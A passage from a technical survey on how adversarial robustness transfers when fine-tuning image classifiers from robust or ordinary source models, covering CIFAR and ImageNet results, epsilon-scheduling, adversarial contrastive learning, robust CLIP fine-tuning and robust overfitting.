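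Equal total distance doesn't make the two attacks equally severe, because enlarging two pictures eightfold in width and height also makes the distance between them eight times as large. When testing attacks limited by total distance, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* increases the limit in proportion to the image's width, so the average change per pixel stays constant.

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned ordinary ImageNet models on clean images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two digit datasets. They attacked the models with perturbation budgets from 0.001 to 0.5 of the pixel range but reported only the lowest and highest accuracy for each attack, so the results don't show how accuracy changes with budget. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD ranged from 23.20% to 49.39%.

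The scores are also hard to believe. With random noise instead of an attack, the same model's accuracy was at most 51.15%, down from 92.44% on clean images. At the smallest budget, random noise changes each pixel value by about a quarter of one brightness level, which should have almost no effect. The test probably contains an error, such as a mistake in preparing the images.

### What a controlled comparison would need

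A controlled comparison would use one robust source model, one fine-tuning method and one attack, and vary one condition at a time. To test similarity, researchers could choose several sets of target classes, some close to the source classes and some far from them, with the same number of classes and training images in each set. Several random splits of this kind would also show how much of the nine-point loss on CIFAR-100 was due to chance. To test image size, they could attack the same CIFAR image before and after enlarging it. Every model would need scores at several perturbation budgets, over all test images.

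Testing only one network may also be misleading. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared the robustness of networks at four image sizes from 64 to 400 pixels, and the most robust network changed with image size on two of its three datasets.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to meet all these conditions for CIFAR and ImageNet. The closest is *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which adapts 40 pretrained networks to six target datasets. It uses a budget of 4/255 for all adversarial fine-tuning and for testing with AutoAttack, and it tunes the training settings separately for each combination. It also tests against two other types of attack and common corruptions such as blur.

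Its results suggest that similarity to ImageNet matters little when the whole network is trained on adversarial images from the target dataset. The best models exceeded 80% accuracy in every test on both Caltech101, which shows everyday objects much like ImageNet's, and Land-Use, which contains satellite images. None did so on the aircraft, flower, pet or car datasets, where the classes are much harder to tell apart.

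The study doesn't include CIFAR or vary the image size. It also fine-tunes every model on adversarial images, so it can't show how much robustness a model would keep after training on clean images.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* uses clean images and keeps the source model, input size and perturbation budget the same across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and three sets of larger photographs. But its source model had no adversarial training. The CIFAR images also needed far more enlargement than the photographs, so the dataset and the amount of enlargement still change together.

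## Whether the source model has to be robust

Most of the transfers described so far began with an adversarially trained source model, but Ngnawé and colleagues point out that nearly all widely used pretrained networks in public repositories had only ordinary training, because robust pretraining takes a lot of computation. A user can still fine-tune an ordinary source model on attacked target images. On CIFAR-10 this works fairly well if every layer can change, but a robust source gave a more robust result in nearly every direct comparison below.

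### Fragile features from ImageNet

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, argue that starting from an ordinary ImageNet model can leave a model less robust than training from scratch. They trained ResNet-18s on clean images from seven target datasets, from scratch or starting from ImageNet weights. They give the attack budgets as 0.5 and 2.0 without a unit. These are almost certainly 0.5/255 and 2/255, since a budget of half the pixel range would let an attacker turn every image plain grey. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

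| Network | Clean | PGD-10, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 95.44 | 57.33 | 18.61 | 1.14 |
| ImageNet source, new final layer | 78.48 | 0.00 | – | – |
| ImageNet source, full fine-tuning | 95.54 | 1.34 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

Full fine-tuning from the ImageNet source raised clean accuracy by 0.1 points but removed nearly all robustness at the smallest budget. The network trained from scratch already had little robustness. Its score fell to 1.14% at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, and AutoAttack found many weaknesses that PGD missed.

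To find where the weakness came from, Zhang and colleagues used universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that each make a network give one chosen label to almost any image. They computed these patterns on the ImageNet model and added them to target images. The fine-tuned networks lost a lot of accuracy, while the networks trained from scratch lost hardly any. In a test on pictures of letters, patterns that fooled the finished fine-tuned network already worked at the start of fine-tuning, so the network had inherited the weakness from ImageNet instead of learning it from the letters.

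Adversarial fine-tuning, unlike fine-tuning on clean images, penalises such fragile features. When Zhang and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, the ordinary source model's accuracy under the weakest PGD attack rose from 1.34% to 74.53%. A robust source model reached 86.93% with the same method, and its clean accuracy was also higher (90.88% against 80.68%). The robust source was more accurate under attack on six of the seven datasets.

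Hendrycks and colleagues also got no substantial robustness from source models trained without attacks or against targeted attacks. A targeted attack has to make the model predict one particular label out of ImageNet's 1,000, which is harder than causing any wrong prediction, so a model can probably resist it with less stable features. But they fine-tuned for five epochs, which may be too few to make an ordinary network robust.

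### How much of the network can change

Hua and colleagues compared ordinary and robust ImageNet versions of two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. They fine-tuned both versions in six ways on CIFAR-10 images attacked with a budget of 8/255. These are the robust accuracies under PGD-10 at the same budget.

| Weights updated | ViT, ordinary | ViT, robust | Swin, ordinary | Swin, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
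| All | 50.45 | 51.62 | 51.79 | 59.12 |
| LoRA | 47.68 | 56.28 | 47.67 | 56.88 |
| Adapters | 29.13 | 52.63 | 32.83 | 55.70 |
| Biases | 31.19 | 52.94 | 35.02 | 56.94 |
| Prompts | 31.40 | 54.25 | 35.12 | 57.38 |
| Final layer only | 0.21 | 35.81 | 1.62 | 37.30 |

The robust source did better in every case, by about 1 to nearly 36 points. With an ordinary source and a frozen feature extractor, the transferred model has almost no robustness, because an attacker can change the features so much that no final layer can compensate. When every layer can change, training on attacked images can make the features themselves more robust.

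Davchev and colleagues found the same pattern in their transfers from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. With an ordinary source, adversarial fine-tuning gave 0.0% robust accuracy when they updated the last layer, 1.0% when they updated the last 18 layers and 39.2% when they updated all 56. A robust source did much better in the first two cases but only slightly better in the third, at 41.3%. Adversarial training from scratch gave 36.1%, so the ordinary source improved on it by 3.1 points and the robust source by 5.2. These differences are small enough that another training run might change them.

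Hua and colleagues conclude that a robust pretrained model is necessary. This is too strong for full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary ViT came within about a point of a robust one. The conclusion is more convincing for Caltech256, where full fine-tuning gave 25.91% with the ordinary ViT and 36.68% with the robust one. The ordinary and robust Swin models scored 34.77% and 49.13%.

Using an ordinary source model trained on more data didn't help either. A ViT from CLIP, trained on a much larger collection of captioned images, reached 45.26% on CIFAR-10 and only 5.29% on Caltech256 with full fine-tuning, below the ordinary ImageNet model on both.

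For CIFAR-100, Hua and colleagues tested only robust sources, so their results don't show how much the source's robustness contributed. Full adversarial fine-tuning of the robust Swin gave 35.62% under PGD-10 and 31.8% under AutoAttack.

### Better accuracy or inherited robustness

A robust source could pass on stable features, or it could help the model learn the target classes and so raise its standard accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unattacked images. In *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2024) fine-tuned models on 12 target tasks with varying amounts of data. They measured accuracy under attack and certified robustness, a guarantee that no attack within the budget can change the label. They attribute the gains from transfer to higher standard accuracy rather than to direct transfer of robustness.

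Hua and colleagues' results allow a rough check. The table shows each model's accuracy under attack after full adversarial fine-tuning.

| Target and network | Clean, ordinary source | Clean, robust source | Share kept, ordinary source | Share kept, robust source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 87.91 | 89.32 | 57% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, Swin | 87.54 | 93.02 | 59% | 64% |
| Caltech256, ViT | 52.82 | 71.01 | 49% | 52% |
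| Caltech256, Swin | 62.71 | 77.35 | 55% | 64% |

For the ViT on Caltech256, most of the robust source's advantage under attack comes from better clean accuracy. If the share of clean accuracy kept under attack had stayed at 49%, the rise in clean accuracy would have added 8.9 of the 10.8 points gained. For Swin on CIFAR-10, the same calculation accounts for only 3.2 of 7.3 points. This calculation may also overstate the effect of clean accuracy, because the extra images that a more accurate model recognises are probably harder than average and easier to attack.

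Two other results don't fit the accuracy explanation. In Davchev and colleagues' experiments, a model fully fine-tuned from an ordinary source was more robust than one trained from scratch, despite having lower clean accuracy (81.5% against 83.9%). Hendrycks and colleagues gained 11.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with almost no change in clean accuracy. Accuracy is evidently only part of what a source model provides.

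Whether the source model has to be robust also depends on the amount of fine-tuning. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, ordinary supervised pretraining gave the best results after 50 epochs of full adversarial fine-tuning, but robust pretraining was clearly better when fine-tuning was limited to five epochs or to the final layer. Chen and colleagues had similarly found, with source models trained on unlabelled images, that adversarial fine-tuning provides most of the robustness and robust pretraining mainly speeds up fine-tuning.

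There are two reasons to be cautious about the benchmark's result for long fine-tuning. The benchmark ranks models by their combined performance on clean images, common corruptions and three types of adversarial attack, so the best model overall may not be the best against the per-pixel attacks considered here. Also, only five of its 40 source models were robust, and all five were trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, while many of the ordinary models were trained on larger datasets.

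### Raising the attack strength gradually

Some models adapted from ordinary sources seem to fail because they never learn the task at all. When Hua and colleagues adapted the ordinary ViT to Caltech256 with LoRA, it classified only 1.01% of clean images correctly. Ngnawé and colleagues studied this problem under full fine-tuning and concluded that the attacks are too strong too early in training.

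When ordinary models were adversarially fine-tuned for 50 epochs with a constant budget of 4/255, their clean accuracy was at least 10 points lower than after fine-tuning on clean images, and in some cases it fell below 5%. Accuracy on held-out clean images began to rise only around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars, and after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft, whose classes are very similar types of aircraft. Models that started learning later finished with lower accuracy.

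Full-strength attacks cause this delay because they can easily change an ordinary model's features. Fine-tuning starts with a random final layer, which has to learn which features go with which label. If attacks can move the features of one class to where another class usually lies, the layer can't learn a reliable mapping. Meanwhile, training the model to resist attacks distorts features that would have been useful for the new task.

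The losses of a Swin transformer on held-out images from Stanford Cars support this account. The loss on attacked images hardly fell for about 20 epochs, and the loss on clean images stayed nearly equal to it. A model that makes almost the same prediction for every image would behave this way, because an attack can't change a prediction that doesn't depend on the image.

The remedy, epsilon-scheduling, changes the training budget from epoch to epoch. If $\varepsilon_g$ is the final budget, the budget in epoch $t$ is

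$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

Ngnawé and colleagues set $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$. With a final budget of 8/255, training then runs as follows:

1. For the first 12 epochs, the model trains on clean images and learns the target classes.
2. From epoch 12, the budget grows by 0.32/255 per epoch. It reaches 3.2/255 at epoch 22, for example.
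3. From epoch 37 to the end, the model trains on attacks at the full 8/255.

They based both values on the Swin transformer and FGVC-Aircraft, the hardest case in their first tests. On clean images, this model reached 90% of its final accuracy by epoch 11. The average delay under constant attacks was about 37 epochs, so the schedule keeps the attacks below full strength for that long.

The attack strength has to rise gradually. Switching the Swin transformer on Stanford Cars straight from clean images to attacks at 4/255 in epoch 12 made its accuracy collapse, and it ended at 1.9% on clean images. The usual schedule gave 84.7% clean and 43.2% robust accuracy. An earlier and somewhat faster rise, from epoch 5 to epoch 25, gave 81.1% clean and 48.6% robust accuracy, so the standard settings don't always give the most robust model.

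#### Expected robustness

Ngnawé and colleagues also introduced a measure called expected robustness, which is a model's average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the final one:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon .$$

In practice, they measure accuracy at every step of 1/255, average each pair of neighbouring scores, and then average the results. This can change a ranking, as in an example with two invented models.

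| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 58 | 45 | 34 | 57.5 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 50 | 44 | 38 | 49.5 |

Model B is more robust at 4/255, but model A has the higher expected robustness because it does better at the smaller budgets. Expected robustness suits a user who thinks attacks of every strength are equally likely. It is less suitable for a user facing a determined attacker, who has no reason to use less than the full budget.

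#### Results on six models and five datasets

The six ordinary models were ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network), ResNet-50 and two CLIP models. The five target datasets were Caltech256, Stanford Cars, FGVC-Aircraft, Stanford Dogs and CUB (bird species). Ngnawé and colleagues tested all 30 combinations of model and dataset at 4/255 and 8/255, using a ten-step version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

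Compared with a constant budget, the schedule improved clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations at both budgets. It improved robust accuracy at the full budget in 21 combinations at 4/255 and 27 at 8/255. The gains were largest where models had failed to learn under a constant budget. For Swin on FGVC-Aircraft at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 4.2% to 69.2% and robust accuracy from 2.7% to 22.4%. On Caltech256, where the model had learned reasonably well under a constant budget, clean accuracy rose from 68.87% to 80.27% but robust accuracy only from 38.10% to 38.67%.

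AutoAttack gave similar results to the usual attack in the few cases checked. Swin's robust accuracy on Stanford Cars at 8/255 was 23.5% under the usual attack and 22.9% under AutoAttack, so a weak attack doesn't explain the gains.

Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust source models, and the comparison shows how much of the gap the schedule closes. The next table gives clean and robust accuracy for ConvNeXt at 4/255.

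| Source and training budget | FGVC-Aircraft | Caltech256 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, constant | 7.6 / 4.5 | 83.3 / 61.5 | 69.6 / 43.2 |
| Ordinary, scheduled | 78.4 / 38.0 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 88.9 / 57.7 |
| Robust, constant | 78.3 / 62.0 | 85.2 / 67.1 | 86.1 / 68.4 |
| Robust, scheduled | 80.2 / 49.7 | 87.9 / 66.9 | 88.4 / 63.9 |

The ordinary source with the schedule matched or beat the robust source with constant attacks in accuracy on clean images, but it was 6 to 24 points behind under attack. At 8/255, the gap was 19 points on FGVC-Aircraft and 8 on Caltech256, even though the ordinary ConvNeXt had trained on a larger version of ImageNet than the robust one. The schedule makes ordinary sources usable on difficult targets, but a robust source is still the better choice for users who mainly want robustness at the full budget. For the robust ConvNeXt, the schedule raised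 clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy on all three datasets.

None of the five datasets is a CIFAR dataset, and the schedule may matter less on CIFAR. Hua and colleagues' ordinary transformers reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 with constant attacks at 8/255. They trained for 20 epochs on 50,000 images, compared with 40 epochs on about 14,600 images for Caltech256, so they had more time to recover from a slow start. A schedule might help more on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10.

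### Claims that ordinary fine-tuned models are already robust

Some researchers report that ordinary transfer gives useful robustness without adversarial training. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues above) found that fine-tuning on clean images made networks more robust than training from scratch. In their clearest example, they transferred a network from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, to 600 handwritten digits from MNIST. The fine-tuned network had 84.96% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.86% for the network trained from scratch. The attack budget was 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 16/255 of the pixel range.

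These scores come from FGSM, which can miss weaknesses that PGD finds. Davchev and colleagues ran both attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-100 network fully fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images. At 8/256, it had 18.5% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. An ordinary network trained from scratch had 20.0% and 0.0%, so fine-tuning brought no benefit on CIFAR-10 even under the weaker attack.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* also contains evidence that FGSM was too weak. In a transfer from MNIST to USPS, another set of handwritten digits, adversarial examples computed on the source model cut the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 17.53%, lower than FGSM computed on the fine-tuned model did. An attacker with full access to the fine-tuned model could use the same examples, so the model's true robust accuracy at that budget can't be above 17.53%. A network trained from scratch kept more than 80% accuracy against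 examples from the MNIST model. As with the universal patterns from ImageNet, fine-tuning had preserved weaknesses that an attacker could find in the source model.

John and Behmanush fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on clean images, and it kept at least 23% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 and between 6.53% and 22.36% on CIFAR-100. The implausible effect of random noise in their test was already a reason to doubt these results, and other figures add to that doubt. The ResNet-50's lowest CIFAR-10 score was slightly higher under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD should be the stronger attack. DenseNet-121's scores under FGSM and random noise are identical to two decimal places on CIFAR-100, and also on SVHN.

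The largest perturbation they allowed was 0.5. If this means half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square, and the model must give them all the same label. True robust accuracy could then be at most 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, well below their lowest scores, so their attack must have missed many changes that would have fooled the model. Even an effective attack couldn't have shown whether ImageNet pretraining helped, because they trained no networks from scratch for comparison.

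## Robust models trained on unlabelled images or on captions

Adversarial training with labels mainly penalises changes that could alter the predicted label. If an attack shifts the features of a spaniel towards those of a terrier, a CIFAR-10 model still predicts "dog" and its loss hardly changes. The same shift could cause an error on a target dataset that separates breeds. A model trained to resist attacks without a fixed list of classes might have features that are stable in more directions, so its robustness might transfer better. Researchers have tried this with unlabelled images and with CLIP, which was trained on captioned images.

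### Adversarial contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a feature extractor to recognise when two pictures come from the same photograph. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, added an attacker. Each training step of their best version, ACL, works like this:

1. Take a batch of unlabelled images and make two views of each, using random crops and colour changes.
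2. Run PGD on both views at once, so that their features move apart and towards those of other images.
3. Update the network to pull the features of the two clean views together, and do the same for the two attacked views.

The attacker raises the same loss that training lowers. For a view with features $z_i$, whose partner has features $z_j$, it is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/t}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/t}} ,$$

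where sim is cosine similarity, $t$ is a constant such as 0.5, and the sum covers all the other views in the batch. Suppose there is only one other image to confuse the view with. If the similarity is 0.9 to the partner and 0.1 to the other image, the loss is 0.18. An attack that changes these to 0.3 and 0.5 raises it to 0.91.

The network also has two sets of batch normalisation parameters, one for clean images and one for attacked images. Anyone who reuses the extractor needs the second set, because Jiang and colleagues found that a frozen extractor using the first had almost no robustness.

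Most later methods change the views. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) introduces RoCL, which attacks one view and pulls its representation towards those of both clean views. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvCL, which attacks the whole image instead of a crop, since a real attacker changes whole images. AdvCL also sorts the images into clusters and trains the network to predict an image's cluster when the image is attacked.

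DynACL, from *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023), starts training with heavy crops and colour changes and gradually makes them milder. Heavy changes help the network learn useful features but also make the training images unlike the test images. *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty, AIR, that discourages the similarities between images and their attacked versions from depending on the crop or colours.

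### Transfers from CIFAR

Xu and colleagues tested transfer in both directions with a ResNet-18. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last row, from *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation*, gives results for the same architecture after ordinary adversarial training on the target dataset with labels.

| Fine-tuning | Source training | CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10: clean | Robust | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100: clean | Robust |
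|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean linear probing | ACL | 60.90 | 18.72 | 32.61 | 9.98 |
| | DynACL with AIR | 59.83 | 25.63 | 31.33 | 12.20 |
| Adversarial linear probing | ACL | 57.35 | 26.92 | 28.58 | 11.09 |
| | DynACL with AIR | 56.65 | 29.32 | 28.70 | 12.70 |
| Full adversarial fine-tuning | ACL | 75.19 | 44.07 | 56.05 | 22.67 |
| | DynACL with AIR | 78.44 | 47.92 | 57.00 | 24.82 |
| None (trained on the target) | – | 84.35 | 46.23 | 58.98 | 23.27 |

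Features learned without labels still depended on the dataset. When Xu and colleagues trained the DynACL extractor with AIR on CIFAR-10's unlabelled images, clean linear probing gave 45.17% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 19.5 points more than with the extractor trained on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 20.45% with the CIFAR-100 extractor and 12.20% with the CIFAR-10 one. Neither extractor was trained with labels, so the lower accuracy after transfer must come from the change of images.

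With clean linear probing, the better source gives a little over half the robustness of direct training. Full adversarial fine-tuning adds far more robustness than training only a new final layer on attacked target images, as it did with labelled sources. It also beats direct training by about 1.6 points on both targets, but on CIFAR-10 that lead may come from the fine-tuning recipe. When *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation* applied adversarial fine-tuning to the labelled CIFAR-10 model, that model's score rose to 48.96%, above the transferred model's.

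Xu and colleagues did not transfer a source model trained with labels for comparison. Kim and colleagues compare RoCL with the figures Shafahi and colleagues published for such models. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, RoCL had 73.93% clean and 18.62% robust accuracy, while the labelled source had 72.05% and 17.70%. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, RoCL had 45.84% and 15.33%, while the labelled source had 41.59% and 11.63%. RoCL used a smaller network, but its lead in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is less than one percentage point, and the two groups trained their models differently.

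Fan and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, using a ResNet-18 for every source model. Their target was STL-10, whose ten classes are nearly the same as CIFAR-10's. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Source training | Clean linear probing, from CIFAR-10 | From CIFAR-100 | Full adversarial fine-tuning, from CIFAR-10 | From CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 22.26 | 19.54 | 33.10 | 29.18 |
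| RoCL | 18.65 | 12.39 | 29.40 | 27.55 |
| ACL | 25.29 | 21.75 | 32.50 | 28.68 |
| AdvCL | 25.74 | 20.86 | 34.70 | 30.51 |

ACL beats the labelled source by two or three points when the extractor is frozen, but falls about half a point behind after full adversarial fine-tuning. This modestly supports the idea that robustness learned without classes transfers better, but only for frozen features. RoCL is behind the labelled source in every column, so its lead over the published figures is probably weak evidence about the effect of labels.

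AdvCL does best overall, but its clusters came from a model trained on ImageNet, which gave it access to many more images. It is unclear how much this helped. On CIFAR-10, *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation* found that AdvCL lost five points under AutoAttack without the ImageNet model, while Fan and colleagues saw almost no difference under PGD. AdvCL's lead over training with labels also depends on the attack. With clean linear probing from CIFAR-100, the lead was 6.7 points under PGD-20 and 1.3 under AutoAttack.

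These gains require much longer training. In Fan and colleagues' timings, ACL took about nine times as long as adversarial training with labels, and AdvCL took 27 times as long. A later method, *ProFeAT* (2024), mainly improved clean accuracy. On transfers to STL-10, it beat DeACL, an earlier label-free method, by roughly 4 to 10 points for models trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 to 6 points for those trained on CIFAR-100.

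### Transfers from unlabelled ImageNet

*Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (2023) applied ACL to Downsampled ImageNet with a WideResNet-28-10. Training on the full dataset would have taken about 650 hours on four GPUs. After a warm-up, the method trains only on a selected subset, which cut the time to 112 hours. It selects the batches that should most reduce how far attacks move the features of held-out images. This distance is closely related to the adversarial sensitivity score.

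The robust accuracies below are again under AutoAttack at 8/255. The ordinary source learned by contrastive learning without an attacker.

| Source | Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10: clean | Robust | CIFAR-100: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean linear probing | 84.36 | 0.01 | 57.34 | 0.01 |
| | Adversarial linear probing | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.32 | 0.06 |
| | Full adversarial fine-tuning | 86.63 | 49.71 | 61.33 | 25.11 |
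| ACL | Clean linear probing | 70.02 | 22.45 | 40.28 | 14.55 |
| | Adversarial linear probing | 63.94 | 31.13 | 33.15 | 14.89 |
| | Full adversarial fine-tuning | 85.23 | 52.21 | 60.25 | 28.24 |

The two scores of exactly 10.00% on CIFAR-10 almost certainly come from a model that gives every image the same label. As with labelled sources, an ordinary source gives no useful robustness with frozen features. After full adversarial fine-tuning, it is only about three points behind a robust source.

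Results from different ways of choosing images somewhat support the view that stability decides the outcome. With a randomly chosen subset, clean linear probing gave 15.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of 22.45%, and 10.50% on CIFAR-100 instead of 14.55%. Clean accuracy differed by less than two points on both datasets.

The same paper also tested labelled sources with this architecture, and their frozen features gave much higher accuracy. With the robust ImageNet network released by Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial linear probing reached 85.90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 63.35% on CIFAR-100, about 22 and 30 points more than with ACL. Robust accuracy was 50.89% and 32.08%, but it was measured with PGD-20 instead of AutoAttack. The labelled source also had all of ImageNet to learn from. However, a labelled source that used only 5% of the images after its warm-up still reached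 79.72% clean and 44.44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the choice of attack rarely accounts for a 13-point difference in models of this kind.

Full adversarial fine-tuning again removes most of the difference. The networks that Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned from their labelled source reach 54.92% on CIFAR-10 and 28.42% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, compared with 52.21% and 28.24% here. Labels may restrict a network less when there are a thousand of them, because a network that must distinguish more than a hundred breeds of dog can ignore few kinds of shift.

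### CLIP on CIFAR without target training

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned pictures to give matching images and captions similar features. To classify CIFAR-10 images, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a frog", and picks the class whose text features are closest to the image's. The text features replace the weight rows of a final layer, so the model needs no CIFAR-10 training images, whereas linear probing needs them to train that layer. This method, called zero-shot classification, is the strictest test of whether robust features can be reused unchanged.

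The original CLIP has little resistance to attacks, so researchers fine-tune its image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures and then test it on other datasets. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the text features fixed and solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(\phi_\theta(x+\delta),\,t_y)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(\phi_\theta(x+\delta),\,t_k)/\tau}}\right] ,$$

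where $\phi_\theta$ is the image encoder, $t_k$ the text features of ImageNet class $k$, and $\tau$ a constant. This is ordinary adversarial training with class names as the final layer, so it brings back the fixed list of classes.

FARE, the method from *Robust CLIP*, keeps the features of attacked images close to the original encoder's. It uses neither labels nor text, so the features should still fit texts about things outside ImageNet. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes FARE as a response to overfitting in TeCoA. PMG-AFT compromises by adding a term to TeCoA's loss that keeps the model's outputs close to the original CLIP's.

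*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports CIFAR results under a 100-step PGD attack at 1/255. The original CLIP correctly classifies 88.18% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 62.81% of clean CIFAR-100 images, but only 7.62% and 2.94% under attack. Fine-tuning with PMG-AFT raises robust accuracy to 40.64% on CIFAR-10 and 17.77% on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning can also greatly reduce clean accuracy. TeCoA lowers it by about 16 points on CIFAR-10, to 72.02%, and by about 22 points on CIFAR-100, to 41.27%.

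PMG-AFT raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 33 points without using any CIFAR images in adversarial fine-tuning, which is good evidence that robust features can be reused. The model's robust accuracy was higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, where it was 29.88%, but CIFAR-10 is a much easier dataset. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 59% of its ImageNet score.

But 1/255 is a very small budget. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 45.8% robust accuracy at 8/255, and so at least about as much at 1/255. An attack at 1/255 harms CLIP more than an attack at 8/255 harms that network, though CLIP may be at some disadvantage because it takes enlarged images.

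Robustness falls quickly at larger attack budgets. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) tested CLIP models adversarially fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, using ten steps of PGD at 4/255. The best model averaged 10.95% robust accuracy over 16 datasets, with 35.77% on STL-10 but only 5.19% on breeds of cats and dogs. Its clean accuracy was 37.58%, down from 61.51% for the original CLIP. The case for reusing CLIP's features unchanged therefore holds for weak attacks and broad classes, but is poor at the budgets that most work on CIFAR uses.

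The paper's own method adjusts each image at test time to counter a possible attack, without changing the model's weights. It averaged 31.02% robust and 58.26% clean accuracy. An attacker who knows about the adjustment could plan for it, so the method needs to be tested against such an attacker before its robust accuracy can be compared with the others.

Recent work on fine-tuning tries to make training less dependent on class names. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* guides fine-tuning with detailed captions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) stays close to CLIP's original training method and finds that this improves both the transfer of robustness and clean accuracy. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE on 14 other datasets, tested with PGD-20 at 1/255.

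## How to keep source robustness during adversarial fine-tuning

Plain adversarial fine-tuning can erase part of what a robust source model learned. Early errors in the new final layer can damage good features, and the network can later start to memorise the attacked target images. Several methods have been proposed to prevent this, and their reported gains on the CIFAR datasets are mostly one to three points. A lucky run, a badly tuned comparison model or a weak attack can also produce gains of that size.

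### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images falls late in adversarial training while the loss on attacked training images keeps decreasing. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured this in networks trained from scratch in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 8/255 peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100, and ended at 48.6%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 28.1% to 21.4%. In ordinary training, by contrast, test accuracy usually keeps improving even after a network fits all its training images.

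The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, but none did much better. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, which had seemed clearly superior. It also came within one percentage point of the 57.4% that Hendrycks and colleagues reached by transfer from ImageNet, although Hendrycks and colleagues tested with 20 PGD steps.

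Robust overfitting seems to be milder when fine-tuning a robust model than when training from scratch. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks of 4/255 on ImageNet. They enlarged the CIFAR images to 224×224 and trained every layer for 60 epochs on attacks of 8/255. Robust accuracy fell by 2.4 points from its peak on CIFAR-10 and by 2.9 on CIFAR-100. Training from scratch gave drops of 8.2 and 6.7 points, but the training schedules also differed.

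### TWINS

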